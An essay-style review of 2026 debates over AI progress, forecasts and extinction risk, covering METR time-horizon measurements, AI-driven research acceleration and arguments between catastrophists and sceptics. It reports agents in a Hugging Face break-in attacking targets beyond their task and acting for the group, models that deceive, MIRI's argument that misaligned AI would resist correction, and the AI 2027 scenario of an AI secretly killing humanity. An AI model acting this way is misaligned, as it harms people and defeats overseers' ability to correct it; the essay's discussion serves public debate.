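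Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, doubts that METR's graph shows general progress. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he objects that success half the time is a low bar for software people must rely on, and that the graph covers only software-development tasks. METR also publishes horizons for 80 percent success, which are much shorter. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours at 50 percent, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80 percent horizon at only four hours. Since the two horizons have grown at similar rates, requiring more reliability mostly delays each milestone. For a fourfold gap, the delay is two doublings, or about seven months at the current pace.

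Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, criticizes METR's method. METR timed a small group of people drawn from its own circles, and it chose tasks that a computer can score, that rarely carry a penalty for mistakes and that involve no other agents. If the people it timed all took twice as long as they should have, correcting for this would halve every time horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The unrealistic tasks are a bigger problem, because models may be improving faster at tidy exercises than at ordinary work. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that no existing scale has a unit of capability that represents the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a unit, the claim that AI is improving exponentially describes results on a particular test and may not hold for AI in general.

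### Work that is hard to score

Kinniment and her colleagues included some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding success, which is much harder when a research idea takes months to judge than when a computer can check the answer.

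Even in programming, passing an automatic test is easier than satisfying a colleague. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. Agents also struggle with everyday errands. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports how leading agents performed on ShellBench, a test involving emails, calendars and receipts. The best agent, Astra, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half the tasks. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 percent of attempts.

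OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which draws on the work of the company's own research staff, estimates that between March and October 2026 agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs but only 35 percent when launching them. Using such data, Naam estimates that AI can succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's tests give a figure 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI. Naam is right that the tests overstate what AI can do in a working laboratory, although success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

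Mathematics is at the other extreme. Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checked text to 76,000. In November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n to the power 9/4 (Andreas Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*). Many specialists had expected the power to be 2. In six papers dated 4 December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, one of the main open problems in topology.

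In September, Gebru and Bender argued in *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, a commentary in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they seemed. Whether or not they were right about the summer, their judgement can't be extended to the autumn.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main result, that scores on an index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports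 that they attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though they considered that share very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR also acknowledges that the index may exaggerate the gain because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out only one such input, but if AI accounts for four fifths of the effect, the other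 inputs can explain little of it.

Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these estimates little weight, with good reason. Its early 2025 experiment had found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, programmers from the original group took an estimated 18 percent less time, and new recruits 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. The real gain may have been larger, because the programmers and tasks that stood to benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment.

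### Adoption and profit

AI use is growing more slowly than AI capability. Citing Census Bureau figures, Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses use AI. In a Gallup survey for the third quarter, 53 percent of US employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

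AI's benefits should appear first in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match. Writing code is one stage in making a product, and someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and find customers.

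AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than one would expect from these figures. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Customers evidently expect to benefit from AI, but their spending doesn't yet prove that they have.

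### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered an explanation for this gap in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing a method from building useful products, and both from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. They argue that society changes at the pace of diffusion, which laboratory breakthroughs do little to speed up.

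Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came roughly four decades after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors and reorganised the work. Where mistakes can do serious harm, caution slows diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. They also warn against using exam results to judge how well AI can do a profession's work. A model can pass the bar exam because the exam tests what is easy to test, but lawyers spend little of their day answering such questions. For these reasons they expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

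AI avoids some of the delay because it needs no new wiring. It reaches people through computers they already own, and can write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. But an employer still has to decide whom to blame when the system errs. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* made the same point in May, arguing that Mythos Preview's record horizon wouldn't by itself persuade companies to let AI work unsupervised.

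A stronger objection is that some consequences can come before diffusion. An AI company can use its newest model in its own research without needing approval from a hospital or a regulator, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests this is happening. A model can also do harm before anyone sells it, as in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to expect employment and economic growth to change slowly, but a weaker reason to dismiss the possibility of a disaster that begins in a laboratory.

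The two sides partly disagree about which evidence to trust. Hanania, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, writes that people who consider AI a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect salvation or ruin listen to people in the industry. Markets can miss what a company keeps secret, and insiders may generalize too far from their own work, to which AI is unusually well suited.

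### Current forecasts

Forecasters who seem to disagree widely are often predicting different events. Legg gives a 65 percent chance of "minimal AGI", the lower of his two levels, before 2028, according to a Digg report in November 2026. His view has been steady since at least the end of 2011, when he wrote in a blog post that his mean estimate for human-level AI was 2028. Hassabis, who defines AGI much more strictly, expects it within two to three years, according to *The Free Press Journal* in October.

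In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier in the year he would have put at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts that AI will match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics, so his forecast depends on similar progress in fields where answers are harder to check. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Erdil saw only about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029.

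Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, now expects that explosion in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that most people in his field still think the extreme dangers are a few years off. In February, before METR's work at Anthropic, METR researcher Thomas Kwa published a simple model that predicted 99 percent automation of AI research around 2032.

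*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a much larger survey, of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, before most of the progress described here. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When the question was about the full automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

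| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65 percent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with every human cognitive ability | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kwa | 99 percent automation of AI research | Around 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Machines better than people at every task | 50 percent by 2047 |
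| Grace and colleagues' respondents | Full automation of every occupation | 50 percent by 2116 |

### Predictions that came too soon

AI's founders were often too optimistic about how soon progress would come. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected the problem of artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. Simon and Newell's two predictions did come true, but decades late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and this autumn's results in mathematics leave little doubt that computers have also discovered and proved an important new theorem.

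More recent experts have made the same mistake. Burrell (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future*, recalls the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, which people quoted back at him during a shortage of radiologists. She also mentions Elon Musk's claims that self-driving cars were about to replace human drivers.

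Burrell draws on the computer scientist Paul Dourish and the technology researcher Genevieve Bell, who named this habit in a 2010 book. They studied "ubiquitous computing", the plan to put small computers and sensors into everyday surroundings, and found that its promoters always wrote about a "proximate future" that was about to arrive. They argue that this focus on the future distracts technologists from the present and excuses them from answering for it. Burrell observes that some version of that future has since arrived, but she still has chores even though she owns an internet-connected washing machine. A promised future can thus keep moving further away even as the technology arrives, because people were waiting for the easier life it was supposed to bring.

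Burrell also argues that such predictions are unfalsifiable, since nobody can disprove something that hasn't happened yet. This is true of predictions that only say "soon", but a forecast of a defined event by a given date can be disproved once the date passes. Hinton's critics could embarrass him because he had said something definite.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions about world events, predicted developments in AI and other fields. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked the short-term predictions three years later and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters had put the chance of AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical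 Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3 percent, and specialists had put it at 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025, ten years before the superforecasters' median date of 2035. Accuracy on these questions had no clear relation to how dangerous a forecaster thought AI would be in the long run, so the result doesn't show that the catastrophists are right about that danger.

Even forecasters who follow AI for a living have underestimated its pace. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would stay below 40 hours. In early March, she admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already looked much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. Astra's time horizon of about a working week is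 close to the top of her range, though METR measured it on a new set of tasks.

Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, has been surprised by both slower and faster progress than he expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were good arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell well short. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate for Anthropic was higher, and Mowshowitz reads it as several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Naam calculates that the same scenario overstates the length of the tasks AI completes inside companies by a factor of more than 100.

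Forecasters have recently tended to expect AI to pass well-defined tests later than it did, and to replace the people who do the corresponding jobs sooner than it has. Predictions of mass unemployment based on when AI produced a mathematical proof are therefore likely to be too early, while someone who doubts that AI will soon pass the next test because radiologists still have work may be underestimating its progress.

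### The 2025 study's technical objections

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argued that the confident timelines of catastrophists and enthusiasts often lacked a solid technical foundation. They claimed that both groups overstated how fast AI was developing and presented uncertain timelines as certain. Their evidence for the first claim has become less convincing since then.

Garibay-Petersen and colleagues cited a finding by Cameron Jones and Leon Bergen that reports of GPT-4 passing the Turing test, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person by conversation, were unfounded. In 2025, Jones and Bergen ran a Turing test that GPT-4.5 passed. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also noted that GPT-4 did much worse on programming problems published after its training. At the 2025 world finals of the leading university programming contest, where the problems are new, OpenAI's system solved all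 twelve and the best human team solved eleven. GPT-4's trouble with arithmetic is not evidence about systems that prove major theorems. When Garibay-Petersen and colleagues wrote that a model forgets every interaction once the conversation ends, ChatGPT could already save notes from one conversation for use in another, though this doesn't change the model itself.

Two other examples need careful interpretation. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer that "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". Their paper also reported that models could make the inference when the first statement was in the prompt, so the curse concerned how models store facts in training and was never good evidence that they couldn't reason. In 2024, critics accused the makers of Devin, an AI programmer, of faking a demonstration of it. That remains a fair warning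 about company demonstrations, but it no longer counts against the general idea that AI can do long programming tasks.

The complaint about false certainty has held up better. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues thought models struggled with problems very different from those people had already solved and digitised, and that no one knew when this would change. Astra's success at unfamiliar games and the new theorems have made the first claim outdated for problems with clear goals. For choosing a research direction or judging whether an argument is good, METR's November results are consistent with both claims. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues also objected that forecasters relied on anecdotes. There is far more measurement now, but much of it comes from companies with products and shares to sell, and Anthropic has withheld the part that METR found most informative.

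The two forecasts they singled out have not yet failed. Amodei's forecast period ends in January 2027 and Altman's in January 2029, counting from *Time*'s January 2024 report.

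## The catastrophist position: danger is approaching fast

Catastrophists argue that AI is advancing so fast that immediate action is needed. Most versions of their argument share four premises and a conclusion.

1. People may soon build AI that far exceeds human ability.
2. Nobody yet knows how to make such AI reliably safe.
3. Safeguards may take longer to develop than the AI itself.
4. If the AI escaped control, people could not undo the failure.
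5. Governments and companies should therefore act now.

### Four versions of the argument

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories said that companies were racing to build systems that not even their makers could understand, predict or reliably control. They called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend the time writing shared safety rules. They asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, but they didn't forecast extinction.

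Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), his essay for *Time*, he pointed out that AI research had taken more than sixty years to get where it was, and guessed that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. Scientists usually learn from failed attempts, but he thought nobody would survive a failed attempt at this. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and wrote that states should be willing to enforce it by bombing a rogue data centre. People still argue about that passage, and Shapira debated it with a critic in *Are AI Doomers "Calling for Violence" Against AI CEOs* after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Yudkowsky had written about governments enforcing an agreement, which is very different from inviting private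 attacks.

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains more fully why superintelligence would be hard to control. An AI that can carry out long and difficult projects has to behave as if it had goals. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system does well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and systems with many different goals could do equally well. If the AI ended up with the wrong goals, it would have reason to gather resources and resist correction, since both help with almost any goal.

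In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, compare AI training with evolution. Natural selection gave people a taste for sweet food because sugar supplied energy, but people then invented sweeteners with no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive. They argue that someone who drops an ice cube into hot water can't predict the path of each molecule but knows that the ice will melt. They propose that an international authority monitor anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024.

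### Why the argument does not need a short timeline

The third premise compares two lengths of time. Let T be the time until the dangerous kind of AI arrives, and L the lead time, which is how long safeguards take to develop. People are unprepared if T turns out to be shorter than L:

P(unprepared) = P(T < L)

Suppose safeguards take three years to develop and a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance of dangerous AI arriving within that time. The chance of being unprepared is then 20 percent, even if the forecaster's median date, by which the chance reaches one half, is 2040.

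The table extends the example with illustrative figures, based on the same forecaster giving a 5 percent chance of arrival within one year, 12 percent within two and 25 percent within four.

| Illustrative case | Chance of being unprepared |
|---|---|
| Safeguards take three years and work starts today | 20 percent |
| Work starts a year late | 25 percent |
| Work starts today and the AI arrives a year later than it would have | 12 percent |
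| Work starts today and the AI arrives two years later than it would have | 5 percent |

Some real forecasts look like this one, such as Erdil's, which has a median of 2040 and a roughly 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. The scenario *AI 2027* was named for the year its authors thought most likely, but as Pinker (2026) acknowledges in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, their medians were somewhat later. If 2027 passes quietly, they will have been wrong about the most likely year, but the danger they describe could still come a few years later.

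The result depends as much on L as on T, but we know much less about L. METR can chart how fast AI's abilities grow, but nobody has a comparable chart for safeguards. If safeguards take thirty years, as Yudkowsky said they could, even the forecaster in the example should expect to be unprepared, whereas if they take six months, the danger nearly disappears.

The chance of disaster also depends on how likely unprepared people are to survive. Two people who agree about timelines and lead times, and so both put the chance of being unprepared at 20 percent, can still disagree widely about it. Someone who thinks that unprepared people would almost certainly die should put the chance of disaster at nearly 20 percent, while someone who thinks that they would survive nineteen times out of twenty should put it at 1 percent.

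### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a series of posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly, and that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but felt they must win the race because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He hoped that American companies would agree to slow down, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

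Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this time, important staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* makes clear that this was his own estimate, not Anthropic's.

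Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?* reports that Hubinger also considers the risk from existing models "low". This is consistent with his 10 percent estimate, which concerns future systems that might improve themselves and gain abilities beyond human control. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mistakenly combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline, although Hubinger's decade runs until 2036.

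Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is better evidence than his percentage because the person who leads a company's alignment research should know whether it has a plan, whereas nobody can observe the probability of extinction.

### Why Amodei changed position

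Three days after Hubinger's post, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He had taken a different position in January in a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Fortune reported that he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. According to Semafor, he warned against "doomerism" as well as complacency, and wanted democracies to outpace autocracies. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, concluded that Amodei had essentially committed himself to the race because he thought others would go ahead regardless.

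Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and he feared that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second is July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and some sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei thinks that equally misaligned but more capable agents could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be a disaster but far short of extinction.

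He proposes three steps. First, each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law impedes such agreements. Finally, democracies would seek whatever verifiable agreements they could reach with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe.

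Amodei still thinks the 2023 pause letter made little sense when it appeared, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models of that period could hardly act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained an extra year or two before AI reached critical capability levels and used it for alignment research. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

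In the illustrative example, a one-year delay cuts the chance of being unprepared from 20 percent to 12 percent, and a two-year delay cuts it to 5 percent. But the delay happens only if the companies that would otherwise get there first also slow down. Anthropic has committed to admitting evaluators, which doesn't by itself delay anything. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call on the day he published it, but supporting a joint slowdown requires nothing of a company until somebody organises one. And if Yudkowsky was right about the thirty years, two more years would not be nearly enough.

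Amodei is not simply a catastrophist. In the same essay he writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

### Whether AI will far surpass people

The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes the idea of AI that is simply "more intelligent" than people. On 20 September, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, challenged him to a public debate about the danger of AI. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because, he wrote, debates reward clever put-downs more than truth. In the letter, he objects that catastrophists treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an all-knowing machine. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by what it can learn about the world through observation and experiment.

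In his reply, Alexander says his argument needs only the fact that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3. He argues that if each generation keeps improving on the last, AI will eventually pass humans, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just before that point. He recalls a dispute from 2022, when Gary Marcus had found that early models couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that later models would get such questions right and Pinker doubted it, but GPT-4 could do the sum.

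Alexander also cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and programming. He compares Pinker's objection to a 2017 spoof paper which argued that machines could never be larger than humans, because things can be large in some ways and small in others. Yet people can tell that a cruise ship is bigger than a person without a theory of size.

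Alexander has the stronger argument in this part of the exchange. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. But his point about experiment is still a good one. A system can prove a theorem just by thinking, but testing a new drug means waiting months to see whether patients recover. This may slow a superintelligence in medicine or weapons research without limiting it much in hacking or persuasion, where it can try things out quickly. OpenAI's Pachocki made the related point in September that an AI can be dangerous if it beats people at enough things, even if it doesn't beat them at everything, according to Outlook India.

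Others accept that AI is very capable but dismiss the danger. The computer scientist Jerry Kaplan thinks we may already have something like AGI, but in an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called extinction by AI a "made-up risk" from science fiction, on a par with aliens landing tomorrow. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) survey such arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism* and discuss an older comparison, that worrying about AI is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Their answer, which also applies to Kaplan's comparison, is that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are already spending huge sums on making AI more capable.

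### Whether a capable AI would be dangerous

Pinker also thinks that many doomsday stories confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that it doesn't supply the end itself. Human beings evolved to compete with one another, but engineers don't have to build machines that want power. He calls scenarios such as the "paperclip maximiser" preposterous. In that scenario, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns everything into paperclips, including our bodies.

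Catastrophists agree that intelligence doesn't supply goals. They tell their own paperclip story because the machine in it has no malice. Singal explains in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that the machine kills people only as a side effect of a harmless-sounding task. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers can reliably give an AI the goals they intend and stop it from pursuing them too far.

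According to The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters*, much of Yudkowsky and Soares' argument makes sense only if AI comes to have real desires. Asked whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win, Yudkowsky and Soares answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." That answer is surely enough for chess, because Stockfish beats its opponents whether or not it wants anything. The agents that broke into Hugging Face likewise pursued a goal nobody had intended, whether or not they had desires. It is less clear that a system without desires would keep a goal for years while people tried to remove it, as the extinction scenarios require.

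According to ITHome, Pinker does take bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints seriously, and he recommends careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control. Experience so far gives some support to both sides. Anthropic found that it was struggling to check training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, as fast as its staff created them. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports that the company then froze and overhauled part of the system. Pinker would probably see this as normal engineering, since people found a fault and repaired it. A catastrophist would notice that a company that takes safety seriously had let its checks fall behind.

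### Whether there is time to prepare

Some sceptics have accepted that AI could one day be dangerous but thought it was too early to act. The computer scientist Michael Littman, whom Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote, compared safety research on AGI to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safeguards may take longer than people expect and AI may come earlier. They compare waiting for clear signs to buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning. Littman's argument, which Amodei's remark about bacteria resembles, was fair in 2015, but it is much weaker now that researchers can experiment on models that deceive and break into computers.

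AI may also help make AI safe. Anthropic already uses it to automate some alignment research, so the faster progress that brings dangerous systems closer could also shorten the lead time. The lead-time calculation treats the lead time as unrelated to the speed of AI progress. In 2023 Yudkowsky was alarmed that OpenAI planned to have a future AI do this work. But people would need to trust the AI's research before they knew how to make an AI trustworthy. They can check a proof or a piece of code, but AI has so far done worst at research whose results are hardest to check.

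Safeguards also include laws, and legislators can't hand their work to AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He notes that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

### Whether people could recover from a failure

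Marcus wrote the best-known reply to Coxon after watching him tell the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against personal attacks and accepts his account of what people at the companies believe. He also expects superintelligence to arrive eventually. But even a superintelligent machine that wanted to take over the world would have to kill every human, and Marcus says he has never seen a catastrophist explain with any sophistication how it would do so. He thinks they underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work.

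*AI 2027* does describe how an AI could wipe out humanity, in a passage Pinker quotes at length as an example of what he finds absurd. In the version that ends badly, an AI first brings prosperity and cures most diseases. Over about three months, it covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, it secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs and activates the germs with a chemical spray, and its drones hunt down the survivors.

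Adding steps to a story makes it less likely, since each step has to happen. Catastrophists answer that the story is only one of many routes to catastrophe. A beginner playing a grandmaster, they argue, can't say which moves will lose the game but should still expect to lose. The comparison only partly answers Marcus' demand for a mechanism, because chess players start with equal forces, whereas people start with all the land, weapons and power stations. In *AI 2027*, the machine wins after people have let it build its own industry. Whether people would do that, and whether they would keep the means to stop it, matters more than the details of the germs.

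The argument also holds if some people survive but humanity permanently loses the ability to correct AI systems. However, the researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2019 that AI may fail in smaller ways first and give people the chance to learn. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how a system will fail or how quickly its abilities will grow, so people should prepare for the worst. July's incident fits Shah's expectation fairly well. It did little damage, it changed Amodei's mind, and Coxon thinks it made agreements to slow down more feasible. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that such lessons come from systems too weak to defeat humanity, and that engineers would still have to ensure that the first system strong enough to do so behaves safely, without having been able to test it in that position.

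### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Many commentators object to putting numbers on extinction. Big Technology, a technology newsletter, calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* argues that no framework exists for assigning such probabilities. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, interviewed by The Irish Times, points to how widely the estimates differ. In 2023 nine forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200 at 30.5 percent. Another study, which included 89 superforecasters, put the chance of extinction by the end of this century at 0.38 percent. Véliz mainly concludes that we are "clueless", though she suspects that the lower figure is nearer the truth.

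The two groups were forecasting different events over different periods, which explains some of this eighty-fold gap, though surely not all of it. *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk from Idle Words, gives an example of a danger that could be calculated. In 1945 American physicists worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire, and they could work out that it wouldn't because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has similar laws for how a superintelligence would behave. A sceptic may conclude that there is no good reason to believe in the danger, while a catastrophist may conclude that if the physicists had been unable to do the calculation, they should have called off the test.

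Some people go further and accuse the forecasters of bad faith, saying that talk of extinction advertises the product. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds by citing a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10 percent or higher. Big Technology also rejects the accusation, arguing that warnings that lead politicians to demand pauses are terrible marketing. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere and widespread, but much weaker evidence that 10 percent is right, particularly as researchers in the similar 2023 survey gave dates for full automation that are hard to reconcile.

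But it would be a mistake to treat an unknown probability as zero. A government has to decide whether to require safety checks even if nobody knows the odds, and doing nothing is one of the choices. How high the probability needs to be depends on the measure. A 0.38 percent chance, or about one in 260, is easily enough to justify putting outside inspectors into a handful of companies. It is much less clearly enough to justify a worldwide ban that states would enforce with bombs, so anyone who proposes the ban needs a higher estimate and better grounds for it.

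### What acting now would achieve

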